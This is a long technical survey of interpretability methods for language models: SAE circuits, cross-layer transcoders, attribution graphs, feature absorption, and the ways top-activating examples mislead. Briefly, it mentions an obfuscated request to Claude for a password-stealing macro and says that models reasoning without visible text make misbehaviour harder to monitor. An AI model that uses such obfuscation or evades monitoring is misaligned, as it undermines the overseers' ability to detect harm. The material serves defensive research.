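The weight formula also works for tokens. As in the first step of WeightLens, described earlier, researchers multiply a feature's encoder vector by the token embeddings to see how much each token would add to the feature's input directly. This gives one number per token in the vocabulary:

de-embedding = W_Eᵀ e_j

where the columns of W_E are the token embeddings.

For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, Dunefsky and colleagues found the highest values for "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are all endings of European surnames. They concluded that the feature generally fires on Polish surnames, but the list is a little broader, because "-oglu" is typical of Turkish surnames and "-chenko" of Ukrainian ones.

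A reader of top-activating examples might well have reached a similar label, but only if the corpus contained enough such names. The de-embedding covers every token in the vocabulary, however rare. It is most useful in the first layers, because in later layers much of a feature's input comes from attention and earlier features, and a token's direct contribution may be only a small part of the total.

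### Circuits of SAE features

The method of Marks and colleagues uses SAEs and leaves the model's own MLP layers in place. The researchers train SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream of every layer, and write each vector as

x = Σ f_i v_i + b + ε

where f_i is the activation of feature i, v_i is its direction, b is a constant vector and ε is whatever the SAE misses. In their SAEs for Pythia-70M, ε accounted for between 1% and 15% of the variance in x. Because the formula includes ε, it is exact, and the researchers can treat every feature and every ε as a node without changing the model's predictions.

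They score each node by comparing two texts, for example "The teacher" and "The teachers". The measure m is the model's preference for a plural verb:

m = log P("are") − log P("is")

The indirect effect of a node is the change in m when the model reads "The teacher" but the node has the value it would have on "The teachers". Measuring this exactly takes a separate run for every node, of which there are many thousands. Marks and colleagues therefore estimate it from the slope:

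indirect effect ≈ (∂m/∂a) × (a_patch − a_clean)

Here a_clean is the node's value on the original text and a_patch is its value on the other text. Suppose a feature for singular nouns has an activation of 3 on "teacher" and 0.5 on "teachers", and the slope of m with respect to this activation is −0.4. The estimated effect is −0.4 × (0.5 − 3) = 1, so changing this one feature would multiply the ratio of the probability of "are" to that of "is" by about 2.7.

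Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all nodes. These estimates were accurate in most of the model but too low for the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. To correct this, the researchers averaged the slope over ten points between the two values, a form of the integrated gradients described earlier. They kept the nodes whose average effect over many sentence pairs exceeded a threshold, and selected the connections between nodes in a similar way.

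The comparison also removes many features that are irrelevant to the contrast, because a feature with the same activation on both texts has an estimated effect of zero, even if it is important in other ways. The circuit thus shows why the model predicts "is" rather than "are", but not why it predicts a verb. If there is no suitable second text, the researchers compare each node's value with zero, and these shared features can remain in the circuit.

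To score a circuit C in the test described earlier, where all other nodes have their average values, they compute

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every node at its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the model's whole preference.

The circuit labelled in detail handles subject-verb agreement in sentences that begin like "The athlete that the managers like". It has two pathways. In one, features in the embedding and the MLP layers detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. In the other, features that detect the boundary of the relative clause help carry this information to the end of the clause. The same features account for much of the agreement in sentences that begin like "The secretaries near the cars", where a prepositional phrase separates the subject from the verb.

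This is a sensible account of how a model could make verbs agree. But the researchers had set a high threshold to keep the labelling manageable, and the 86-node circuit they labelled had a faithfulness of only 0.21, which means it accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour. Circuits of similar size did much better on average in their main test, so 86 nodes can be enough for other sentences.

### Attribution graphs

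Ameisen and colleagues use the exact attributions that transcoders allow, and build a separate graph for each prompt. They also change the transcoder. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for that layer and each later one. The reconstructed output of MLP layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a_k, summed over all layers k up to ℓ

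where a_k is the list of feature activations in layer k. The reason for this design is that successive layers often strengthen the same signal. When the researchers traced the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, they found a path made up of seven features that all responded to Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder represented them with features in the first layer. In a comparison on a prompt about capitals, the average path from the prompt to the output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

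The shorter path can also be misleading. In the graph from ordinary transcoders, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this. If the language model does use this reinforcement, the cross-layer graph is wrong about the mechanism, even though it gives the right answer.

The researchers construct a graph as follows:

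1. They run the model on the prompt and record the activations, the attention patterns and the factors by which normalisation rescales the stream.
2. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP layer's, they add the difference as an error node. The replacement now matches the model exactly on this prompt.
3. They hold the attention patterns and the normalisation factors fixed. Each feature's input is then an exact sum of contributions from earlier nodes.
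4. They calculate each connection as the source's activation times its weight to the target. The weight includes the paths through attention heads.
5. They remove the nodes and connections with little influence on the output.
6. They label the remaining features and group them.

The finished graph contains features, the tokens of the prompt, error nodes and possible output tokens.

Fixing the attention patterns makes the sums exact, but it means the graph can't show why the model attended to one token rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph shows that features for the earlier "Sally" activate features that promote "Sally". It doesn't show that attention heads find the right word because it followed "Aunt" before. Similarly, when the model picks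 option B in a question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer to the letter B but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. A head's attention score is the product of something it reads at the current position and something it reads at the earlier one. The score therefore splits into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. For the second "Aunt" in the example, a relevant pair would be a feature for "Aunt" at the current position and, at the position of "Sally", a feature for words that follow "Aunt". The number of pairs makes this difficult. With a hundred active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 pairs for each pair of tokens.

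Error nodes also leave gaps in a circuit, because they have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one. In most published examples, enough of the graph remained to work with. But when someone used scrambled capitals and spelling to ask Claude for a password-stealing macro, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error nodes. The researchers could see that features related to refusing were active, but not what had activated them.

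### Pruning the graph and grouping its features

To decide what to remove, Ameisen and colleagues calculate how much each node influences the output along all paths. They take the absolute value of every connection and rescale them so that each node's inputs add up to 1. If A is the resulting table of connections, the total influence is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A covers direct connections, A² covers paths of two steps, and so on. Suppose that an output token gets 60% of its input from feature X and 40% from feature Y, and Y gets half of its input from X. The influence of X is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the influence of Y is 0.4. Because of the absolute values, a feature that strongly suppresses the output ranks as high as one that strongly promotes it.

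The researchers use one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym, to show the effect of different thresholds. The completeness score is the share of the important nodes' inputs that the graph accounts for, with removed nodes counted as errors.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

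A person could label 55 features in an afternoon, but many graphs are larger, often with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections even after pruning. The published diagrams are much simpler because the researchers also group features by hand into "supernodes".

Another of their prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", and their examples show the word in different cases and contexts. The researchers draw them as one box labelled "Digital" because only the word's first letter matters for this prompt and all three have positive connections to the same later features. This box leads to features that promote a D in the right place, and those lead to features that promote "DAG".

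The researchers group features by the texts that activate them, the tokens they promote and their connections. Which of these criteria they use depends on the mechanism they want to illustrate. They tried to automate the grouping by clustering the features, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed.

The researchers had to group features because individual features are often narrower than the concepts of interest. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. The features of larger cross-layer transcoders were even more specialised.

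Still, grouping features by hand gives the reader a lot of freedom. In a graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan, the researchers included a feature that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on his name. Someone who labelled it from its top examples, without seeing the prompt, would probably have called it a synergy feature. The researchers had good reason to include it, since it was active on the name and connected to the relevant later features. But a reader who already knows what a prompt is about can find something relevant in many features with mixed examples. Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how coherent their groups are. They also chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem.

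### How a model chooses "an" before "accountant"

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* applies this procedure to openly available models, with an ordinary transcoder for each MLP layer. One prompt contains an example sentence about a biologist, followed by "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural completion is "an accountant", so a model has to choose the article before it writes the noun. The researchers asked whether the model already represents "accountant" at that point, and whether this causes it to choose "an".

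They first tested whether the models predicted "an" in sentences that required it. Qwen-3 14B did so more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest models in the same family, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always predicted "a", the more common article.

The researchers then computed a graph for each prompt and inspected some of the graphs. They labelled each feature from its top-activating texts and the tokens it most promotes or suppresses, and grouped features with similar meanings. In the graph for the accountant prompt, features for "accountant" feed into features that promote tokens beginning with "acc". Those features activate others that promote the article "an".

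The top-activating texts support the label "accountant" but not the idea that these features represent a plan. The features seem to fire wherever the word or concept is relevant, not only when the model is about to use it. The evidence for planning is that, in this prompt, the features are active on the word "is", two tokens before "accountant", and are connected to the choice of article.

For the experiments, the researchers replaced their own judgement with a rule. A feature counts as a planning feature if it is active at the last token of the prompt and either promotes the planned word (or its beginning) or has that word in at least five of its ten top-activating texts. The researchers found similar features with this rule as they had by hand, and others can apply it in the same way.

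Setting the planning features to zero made the model worse at predicting "an". Multiplying their activations by five on prompts that a model had got wrong greatly improved its predictions of "an". Neither change had much effect on sentences that require "a", presumably because the model chooses "a" by default. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help, but setting random features to zero occasionally did some harm.

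These results show that the features matter, but the circuit could be simpler than the graph. The "accountant" features might promote "an" directly, without any features in between. To test this, the researchers changed the planning features again while holding all other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, and amplification reduced performance as often as it improved it. The intermediate features therefore seem to be needed, which is evidence for the connections in the graph and not just for the labels.

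The model may instead treat "an accountant" as a single long word and not plan at all. The researchers argue against this with prompts like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose "is" because the answer is 1. They found planning features for the answer here too, and "is 1 dog left" is much less plausible as a single word. An equivalent Spanish task with "el" and "la" was less successful. The planning features fired on the English noun, which has no grammatical gender to determine the article.

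The planning features account for only a small part of the total influence on the output, though the share is larger when the model predicts "an" correctly. The researchers suggest that much of the rest passes through features that recognise the need for an article and promote "a" and "an" equally. An attribution graph includes these features because it shows why "an" scores highly, not why it scores higher than "a". Using paired texts, as Marks and colleagues do, would remove many of these features.

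### Do the last features explain the prediction?

The accountant circuit ends in features with an obvious relation to the output. An objection on the forum LessWrong is that circuits often don't, and that this makes the rest of the graph useless as an explanation. It came from people who had replicated Marks and colleagues' method on GPT-2 Small. For each of five prompts, they looked at the feature with the largest effect on the prediction and at the tokens it promoted:

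| Prompt | Most likely next token | What the top feature promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ) | Closing parentheses, forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | Jordan | Surnames of various Michaels |
| Make America Great | Again | Capitalised transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | question | "Question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | hello | Computer code |

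By their count, the feature matched the prediction in only two cases, the parenthesis and "question". Even in those cases, the strongest connections into the feature came mostly from features whose meaning was unclear.

Five prompts are too few to estimate how often this happens, and requiring a single feature to identify the answer is a strict test, because the model's scores are sums over many features. A feature for the surnames of Michaels and another for basketball could together single out "Jordan", even though neither does so alone. The replication also measured effects on one text at a time, without the comparison that removes features common to several possible answers. The unclear connections further back are a more serious problem, because a circuit is supposed to show how the final features became active.

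The critics blamed SAEs that describe each part of the model separately, and suggested that cross-layer transcoders would do better, citing the addition circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the accountant circuit comes from single-layer transcoders and its final features are readable, so the choice of task may matter more. The researchers designed the accountant prompts so that one noun would determine the answer, while famous quotations probably depend on memorised text that is harder to divide into steps.

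A readable last feature isn't enough to explain a prediction either. In the graph for "Aunt Sally", the last features promote "Sally". These match the prediction exactly but explain almost nothing about how the model arrived at it.

### Where the method stands

Attribution graphs are now much easier to produce than to interpret. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a public library for creating them and a website for exploring them. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that the library soon covered small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and that EleutherAI released a separate library. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights July 25*, the method worked on several models but could explain only a minority of prompts.

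In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) aims to replace every attention and MLP part of GPT-2 with transcoders. Separate transcoders for the two sides of the attention score use about 10 to 20 active features per token, which would keep the number of feature pairs in the hundreds.

The largest groups have moved away from complete explanations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could address more directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where much of the work on attribution graphs was done. The Anthropic team had mainly aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact. It now prioritizes research that could help with AI safety immediately or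 within 6 to 18 months.

Part of the reason is urgency. Lindsey writes that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to notice bad behaviour by reading what they write. Anthropic also needs to investigate past incidents of models misbehaving. The other part is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while work on tools that translate internal activity directly into text is making better progress. Anthropic already uses such tools for monitoring, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

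Some researchers have returned to the model's own neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the classic evidence for superposition was misread and that most neurons are understandable without a second network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steering with them worked about as well as trained methods. This approach needs no transcoder and has no reconstruction error, but it still depends on reading examples, since Shone and Dunlap chose their neurons partly by the passages that activate them most.

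## How top-activating examples mislead

A person or a language model interprets a feature, a connection or a whole circuit by reading lists of passages. Each list contains only passages from one corpus that strongly activated a feature. Readers may all see the same pattern in a list, but that pattern may poorly predict when the feature fires on other text.

### Different patterns in different corpora

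Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, gave an early and influential demonstration with BERT, an older language model from Google. They represented each sentence by a vector of 768 numbers from the model's last layer. They called each number a neuron, although these are not the hidden MLP neurons discussed so far. They then ranked 624,712 sentences from four corpora by the value of a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences were very different in three of the corpora:

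- In questions from the website Quora, people asked about the meaning of songs.
- In Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, the sentences began with a date and reported an event.
- In novels, a character took something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

Each list suggests a label, and the three labels have nothing in common.

To find out how often this happens, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a random weighted combination of all 768 numbers), or random sentences. The annotators didn't know whether a set contained top sentences or random ones.

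| Ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Across the four corpora, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. The samples are small, but the top sentences for random directions had a pattern as often as those for neurons, even though there is no reason to expect a random direction to represent anything in the model. So a clear pattern is weak evidence that a direction is a meaningful unit of the model.

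The researchers' main explanation is geometric. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close together and have something in common. Each corpus also occupies its own region of the space, and a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's corpus from its vector. Suppose that on some direction, questions about songs score about 3, dated events about 2 and characters reaching into pockets about 1. The top-activating examples then depend on which of these a corpus contains, even though the direction doesn't represent any of them.

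Unusual sentences made the top-ten lists more alike. In the Quora corpus, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of the places in these lists, and one question about a rap lyric appeared in the lists of 56 neurons. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed these outliers. The number of patterns annotators saw per direction varied from 0.56 for one person to 1.6 for another.

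Some directions did have a stable meaning. For 1.9% of pairs of a neuron and a common token, the token became steadily more or less frequent in all four corpora as the neuron's value rose. Chance would produce this for fewer than one pair in a million. But within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of pairs showed such a trend, so most of the trends found in one corpus did not hold in all the others.

### Whether broad corpora and sparse features solve the problem

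In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied MLP neurons whose output weights point strongly towards one token, such as "only" or "together", and the attention heads that activate them. They argue that their work may avoid the illusion because such neurons probably do the same thing in every context, and because they took their prompts from the Pile, a large mixture of web text, code, books and academic writing. For each of 50 neuron-head pairs, the top prompts came from at least two parts of the Pile, and usually from three to five.

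The argument from output weights is strong because the weights don't depend on the corpus, but it applies only to neurons of this kind. The argument from breadth is weaker. A pattern that appears in both code and novels is unlikely to be peculiar to either, but in the invented example above, combining all three kinds of text would produce a list made up entirely of questions about songs. The label would then be stable only because the other patterns no longer reach the top of the list.

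Top examples from a broad corpus can also miss a minor use of a feature. If 2% of a feature's strong activations have a second meaning, there is about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) that a list of 20 examples will include none of them. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that they looked only at the strongest activations, and that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum only in one kind of text.

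Sparsity also helps readers judge which corpus's top examples to trust. BERT's neurons have some value on every sentence, so every corpus has a top ten, even if it contains nothing relevant. An SAE feature is zero on most tokens, and it should fire rarely or weakly in a corpus without the text it responds to. If its maximum activation is 0.4 in one corpus and 12 in another, a reader knows to trust the second list. This check would often have failed for BERT, where the activations of the top ten sentences overlapped in 38% of the comparisons between two corpora.

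As described earlier, the choice of corpus hardly affects the average label score for SAE features, but it can greatly change an individual feature's score. Counting the distinct patterns each feature shows across corpora, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, would be a more direct test. On present evidence, broad corpora and sparse features probably reduce the risk that a feature's top examples show different patterns in different corpora, but a researcher can't assume that a particular feature is free of this problem.

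### When the strongest examples are not typical

Even within one corpus, the strongest activations may differ from the rest. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measures this with a sorting test. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, sees ten passages that activate one feature and ten that activate another, then decides which feature a further passage belongs to. The judge doesn't write a label, so the test measures only whether each feature's passages have enough in common to be recognisable.

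The researchers ran 500 trials for each setup and compared transcoder features with MLP neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Because a neuron's activation in a gated MLP layer can be positive or negative, they treated the two signs as separate features. One version of the test used the ten passages that activated each feature most strongly. For the other, they sorted each feature's passages by activation, divided them into ten equal groups and drew one from each.

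The judge did about as well on neurons as on transcoder features when it saw only the passages that activated them most strongly, but noticeably worse on neurons when the passages came from the whole activation range. Someone who read only the top examples would have thought the two were equally easy to interpret. The test is fairly lenient, since two features picked at random usually have little in common, and it doesn't show that transcoder features keep a single meaning throughout their range.

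A single neuron can activate strongly on several themes. One neuron fires on "red" but also on words for transparency, displaying and redirecting. An algorithm sorted the strongest activations of each of 50 neurons into 16 groups, and Claude Sonnet could tell two groups from the same neuron apart 93% of the time. Some of these groups may be variants of one meaning, though, as passages about red wine and red traffic lights would be.

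An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a feature fires on 10,000 tokens, and a label fits all of the top 200 but only 40% of the rest. It fits

200 + 0.4 × 9,800 = 4,120

tokens, or 41% of the total. A reader who checked every one of the top 200 would find no exceptions. By contrast, five examples drawn at random from all 10,000 would all fit the label only about 1% of the time (0.412⁵). A small random sample is therefore a much better check of a label's coverage than a long list of top examples.

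Counting tokens may understate how well the label fits if weak activations matter less to the model. Suppose the top 200 tokens have an average activation of 10, and the others average 1 whether or not the label fits them. The label then accounts for 50% of the feature's total activation, compared with 41% of its tokens. In a circuit, however, the most relevant examples are those with about the same activation as on the prompt under study. If that activation is well below those of the top 200, the label in this example is more likely to be wrong than right, however well it fits the top examples.

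### Tokens on which the feature should fire but doesn't

Sampling from all activation levels still misses some errors, because the feature fires on every passage in the sample. A label such as "words that start with S" also implies that the feature fires on all such words, which no list of activating examples can confirm.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines a feature of this kind in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. It fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". A separate feature fires on variants of "short" instead. This is feature absorption, mentioned earlier as a possible cause of negative connections.

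The model still needs the information that "short" starts with S, and the researchers checked where it comes from. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find the direction in the model's activations that best separates words starting with S from other words. The "short" feature was only about a fifth as closely aligned with this direction as the general feature, but about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. When they prompted the model to name the first letter of "short", setting this feature to zero affected the answer far more than zeroing any other feature. The effect disappeared when they removed the S direction from the feature beforehand.

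Absorption follows from how SAEs are trained. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the rest of what the model represents about "short". Assume both have length 1 and are at right angles. The SAE can reconstruct s + w in two ways:

- It can use two features, one for s and one for w, each with an activation of 1. The sparsity penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2.
- It can use one feature with the direction (s + w)/√2 and an activation of √2. The penalty is proportional to 1.41.

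Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the single feature. Training a TopK SAE similarly favours it, because it leaves room for another feature among the k active features.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small experiment with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only with another, the SAE learned a general feature that switched off whenever the specific one was present. The other two features were unaffected.

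The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing the number of features or the sparsity did not remove it. In SAEs with few active features per token, first-letter features tended to be precise but missed many words. With many active features, they tended to miss fewer words but fire on more wrong ones. No SAE identified first letters as well as the linear probes did.

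The general S feature had an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines precision (the share of the feature's activations that are on S words) with recall (the share of S words on which it fires). With perfect precision, that score would mean a recall of about 68%. Every example in a list of the feature's activations would then be an S word, even though the feature failed to fire on almost a third of S words.

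The S feature might therefore be present in the spelling circuit for "sharp" and absent from the one for "short". The model may use the same direction for both words, with the SAE dividing it between two features. But a reader of the circuit for "short" would see a feature labelled "the word 'short'" promoting the answer S, and might conclude that the model had memorised this word's spelling separately.

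Kim and colleagues describe a similar pair in Gemma 2 9B. One feature fires on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", and another fires only on "state". Each label seemed accurate on its own, and an expert noticed the problem only by comparing the two sets of examples. The three experts found such arbitrary splits in only 18 to 57 of 16,384 features. However, by default they saw only pairs whose directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.40. The "short" feature had a similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, so a search of this kind would probably miss many cases of absorption.

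It is less clear how common absorption is in transcoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that its transcoders don't show absorption by default, but that some changes to training can produce it.

### Interpretable features in untrained models

A clear label that predicts a feature's activations well is not enough to show that the model learned the concept. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing from text. The automatic scores for these models' SAE features do not distinguish them from trained models.

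SAE features can have consistent top examples even when the model's weights are random, probably because text has structure of its own. A model with random weights still gives each token its own vector, so an SAE can find a feature that fires only on "Berlin". Its top examples would be perfectly consistent, and a label would predict its activations almost without error. Many of the clear patterns that Dunefsky and colleagues saw in SAE features were of this single-token kind. Such features may reflect the text more than what the model has learned from it.

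Labels scored close to chance in the earlier control by Paulo and colleagues, which used an SAE with random weights on a trained language model. Together, the two results suggest that high scores require a trained SAE but not necessarily a trained language model. Even the SAE may need less training than expected. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several tests.

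The features of trained models can still be meaningful, since a trained model also has to represent "Berlin" and may well use that feature. But the score isn't evidence that it does. Measuring connections may be more useful, although the comparison of trained and random models by Farnik and colleagues doesn't settle the question either.

### Other languages, scripts and wordings

A feature's label usually names a concept, but its top examples come mostly from the languages that dominate the corpus. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested whether features respond to the same content when its form changes. Serbian is useful for this test because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert between them without loss. If a feature responds differently to the two versions of a sentence, the difference can't come from the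 sentence's meaning or wording.

The test used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, with paraphrases that native speakers had checked. Karne ran them through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which SAE features were active on the last token. For each sentence, Karne selected features that were active on both the English original and a Russian paraphrase, and that had labels describing content rather than grammar or spelling. Karne counted a miss each time one of these features was inactive on another version of the sentence.

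| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In English, rewording alone caused 7% to 15% of the features to fail to activate. Failures were more common in Serbian, and the gap grew in later layers. In layer 53, features failed to activate on Cyrillic sentences 1.35 times as often as on the same sentences in Latin letters. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in every version except Serbian Cyrillic.

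These features respond to meaning to some extent. The sets of features active on an English sentence and on its Russian paraphrase had an average overlap of 0.39 (shared features divided by all features active on either), compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. The labels are therefore often right about the concept but don't specify the languages in which the feature detects it. Karne suggests that features work less well on forms that are rare in the training data. The order of the languages fits this idea, but four versions of the same sentences are too few to test it.

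The miss rates probably overstate the problem for two reasons. Karne selected features that were active in English and Russian, which favours those languages, though it doesn't favour one Serbian alphabet over the other. Karne also counted only activity on the last token, so a feature that fired earlier in the sentence counts as a miss, and changes in word order may explain some misses. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets is the least affected, because the words and their order are identical. A simple improvement would be to write labels from examples in several languages.

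### Where automatic explanations go wrong

A poor label can result from a poor explanation of a good feature or from a feature that has no simple explanation. Kim and colleagues built DECODE, an interactive system, to separate these cases. Experts compared pairs of features with similar directions, then compared each feature's labels with its examples, and finally decided why the unsuccessful labels had failed. The full breakdown for the three experts is as follows:

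| Diagnosis | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label fits | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| No coherent pattern in the examples | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Label misses the context, such as topic or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Label misses a surface pattern, such as part of a word | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Concept split arbitrarily between two features | 57 | 18 | 42 |

By these counts, a better explainer model would help with only 5% to 9% of the features, those whose examples had a pattern that the label missed. Most of the other failures had no pattern to describe, so fixing them would require a better SAE.

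Automatic scores were poor at detecting this kind of failure. Kim and colleagues compared the experts' work with a version of the procedure that used only score thresholds. On a reference set of 233 features, this version identified 10% of the features without a coherent pattern and classified 58% of them as well explained. The experts identified 67% to 87%. The scores may have missed these features because random passages are easy to reject, even with a vague label such as "technical writing".

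The diagnoses are uncertain. One researcher labelled the features independently of Claude Opus 4.8, then read its reasons and chose the reference answers, so these reflect one person's judgement. The experts' verdicts had an average F1 score of 0.60 to 0.65 against these answers across the five categories. The verdicts that a classifier then assigned to the remaining features scored only 0.23 to 0.29, although the reference set contained many difficult cases. The experts' counts of missed surface patterns ranged from 70 to 1,187, so the counts for the smaller categories are little more than guesses.

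An expert judging one feature read its machine-written description, "missing", found few matches in the examples and rejected the label. On a second look, the expert noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted it. The examples alone don't show whether the expert had discovered a pattern expressed in different words or had made the examples fit a description already in mind.

### How errors add up along a circuit

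An explanation of a circuit usually depends on several labels at once. Suppose a path runs through three features, and each label is right with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. The probability that all three are right is 0.8³ = 0.51. Longer paths need much better labels:

| Probability that each label is right | 3 features | 5 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 51% | 33% | 11% |
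| 0.9 | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 95% | 90% |

The reader also has to interpret the connections. If the path has two connections and the reader has a 90% chance of interpreting each correctly, the chance that the whole account is right falls from 51% to 41%.

The errors are unlikely to be independent, because the labels usually come from the same corpus and the same explainer. If each of three labels has a probability of 0.8 of being right, the chance that all three are right is about 51% if the errors are independent, but it can be anywhere from 40%, if no two labels are ever wrong together, to 80%, if they are always right or wrong together. A shared cause, such as a corpus with little text in the relevant language, would bring the chance closer to 80%, but when the account failed, several labels would tend to be wrong at once.

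Grouping similar features can make an account more reliable. If three features play the same role and each label has an independent 0.8 probability of being right, at least two of the three labels will be right about 90% of the time. A circuit with many features can therefore be as trustworthy as one with few, because reliability depends on how many separate steps have to be right.

A reader may feel more confident when all the labels fit together into a sensible story. How much confidence the story should add depends on how often a set of labels with an error would also make sense. In the example with three features, suppose that a fully correct set always makes sense. If a set with at least one error makes sense only a quarter of the time, a sensible story raises the probability that all three labels are right from 51% to 81%. If a set with an error makes sense 80% of the time, the probability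 rises only to 57%. The second case may be closer to reality when the reader already knows the prompt and the model's answer, as with the "synergy" feature in the Michael Jordan graph.

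## Testing labels and connections by blind prediction and intervention

Someone who has already read a feature's top-activating examples can usually find a circuit that seems to explain them. Dunefsky and colleagues describe two ways this confirmation bias can mislead. A researcher may look only for connections that fit the pattern in the examples and miss others that reveal something different about the feature. The researcher may also ignore any wrong explanations the circuit method produces because they don't match the examples, and so overestimate the method.

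One remedy is to predict from the circuit what the feature responds to, write the prediction down, and only then look at its top-activating examples. Another is to change something inside the model and check whether the result matches the prediction made from the label or connection.

### Guessing what a feature responds to without seeing the text

Dunefsky and colleagues tried the first remedy on randomly chosen features from a transcoder for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. They followed three rules:

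1. They could not look at the tokens of any passage. They referred to passages and tokens only by number.
2. They could run the hidden passages through the model and use the resulting activations and attributions.
3. They could use anything calculated from the weights alone, including de-embeddings, the lists of tokens that directly activate a feature.

Under these rules, the researchers could still learn much of a passage from the de-embeddings of active features in the first MLP layer, because those features tend to respond to single tokens. In a stricter version, which they call a restricted study, they also could not use information about which first-layer features were active. They could still follow weights back to first-layer features and read their de-embeddings, but they didn't know whether those features had fired on the passage.

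The study they describe most fully used the ordinary rules, and went as follows:

1. They ran 12,800 passages through the model and found 11 in which the feature's activation exceeded 11. They chose one in which it reached 11.91 on token 37.
2. Two first-layer features at token 37 contributed strongly, and both had variants of the semicolon at the top of their de-embeddings. The researchers concluded that token 37 was a semicolon.
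3. They then looked at contributions from earlier tokens through attention heads. They found a feature for years such as 1973 and 1967 at token 36, and one for opening brackets at token 31. A layer 6 feature at token 35 had strong weights from two first-layer features, one for Eastern European surname endings and one for English surnames.
4. An opening bracket, a surname, a year and a semicolon suggested an academic citation.
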